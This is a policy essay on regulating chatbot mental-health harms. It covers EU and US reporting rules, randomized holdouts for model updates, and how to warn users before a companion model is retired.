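Companies in this category must assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Under the Act, these include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Companies must assess the risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study the same risks. They could ask for the date of each update, the share of users who received it, and weekly counts of conversations about self-harm.

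It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary conversations. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' questions, including by searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) take the view that many of the resulting questions will be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

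The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. This works better for a single case with a traceable cause than for a rise in crisis contacts from 200 to 240, because nobody can tell which 40 people would have been safe without the update.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An annual total is little help in judging a single update. If an operator makes 200 referrals a week, the total is about 10,400, and 40 extra referrals in one bad week would raise it by less than 0.4%. The number of referrals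 also depends on how well the chatbot recognises a crisis, so it can rise because the product has become safer.

Other US states have followed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 state chatbot laws passed in 2026 by the end of July. Many proposals are modelled on California's law, and annual reports on safety and incidents are a common requirement. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions may exempt mainstream chatbots, and finds that independent testing and incident reporting are still lacking. It suggests that Virginia require reports of harmful incidents and have local mental health services record crises linked to digital products. These records would be more useful if companies also had to publish a dated log of product changes, because investigators could then check whether crises rose after a particular update.

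### Holdouts, rollbacks and advance warning

Some people raise the serious objection that a holdout is an experiment on users who have not knowingly agreed to take part. But releasing an untested update to everyone is also an experiment, and the company learns less from it. A random holdout is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better. Continuing it becomes wrong once the company has good evidence that one group is worse off.

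A company should not hold back a fix for a known danger. If it discovers that a chatbot has been giving people instructions for self-harm, it should correct the chatbot for everyone at once, and researchers can study the effect as an interrupted time series. For other changes, the company can tell users in general terms that it tests different versions, set a rule for stopping a test early, and have someone outside the product team watch the results. It can also let people opt out, but only before it assigns the versions, so that the groups remain comparable.

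Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem but bring back the selection problem. After the April update, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in test phase before some releases. Volunteers could describe problems that a rating button misses, as OpenAI's expert testers did, but their reports cannot replace a randomized comparison.

Detecting harm early also makes it easier to remove the cause humanely. OpenAI reversed the April update after a few days, before many people could have become attached to the new personality. When it first withdrew GPT-4o, in August 2025, people had been using the model for more than a year. A company that takes a year to notice a problem may have to choose between leaving a harmful product in place and taking away something people depend on.

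Warning users seems to help when the danger is not urgent. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, had 26 people interact with an AI companion, then ended it either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt significantly less loss (p = 0.011), especially less sadness. The benefit looked larger among people who felt more connected to the companion (1.55 standard deviations) than among those who felt less connected (0.81).

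The comparison between more and less attached people is very uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, each of those two figures comes from six or seven people who got a warning and six or seven who didn't, so chance could easily explain the difference between the figures. The participants also lost a companion they had met for the study, which may be very different from losing one after two years. Kim and colleagues found no commercial disadvantage to giving a warning, but 26 people are too few to rule one out.

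It is even less clear what the warning should contain. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes that companies give users an explicit ending, so they know the companion is gone, and design it to direct them towards other people. These ideas, drawn from research on grief, are reasonable but still need testing with people who are losing a companion.

A company retiring a model could test longer notice and guided farewells while still warning everyone. It could give every user at least two weeks' notice, randomly choose some to receive four, and separately offer a guided farewell to a random half of users. Surveys before the announcement and for several months afterwards would show whether the extra time helped people prepare or only gave them longer to dread the loss.
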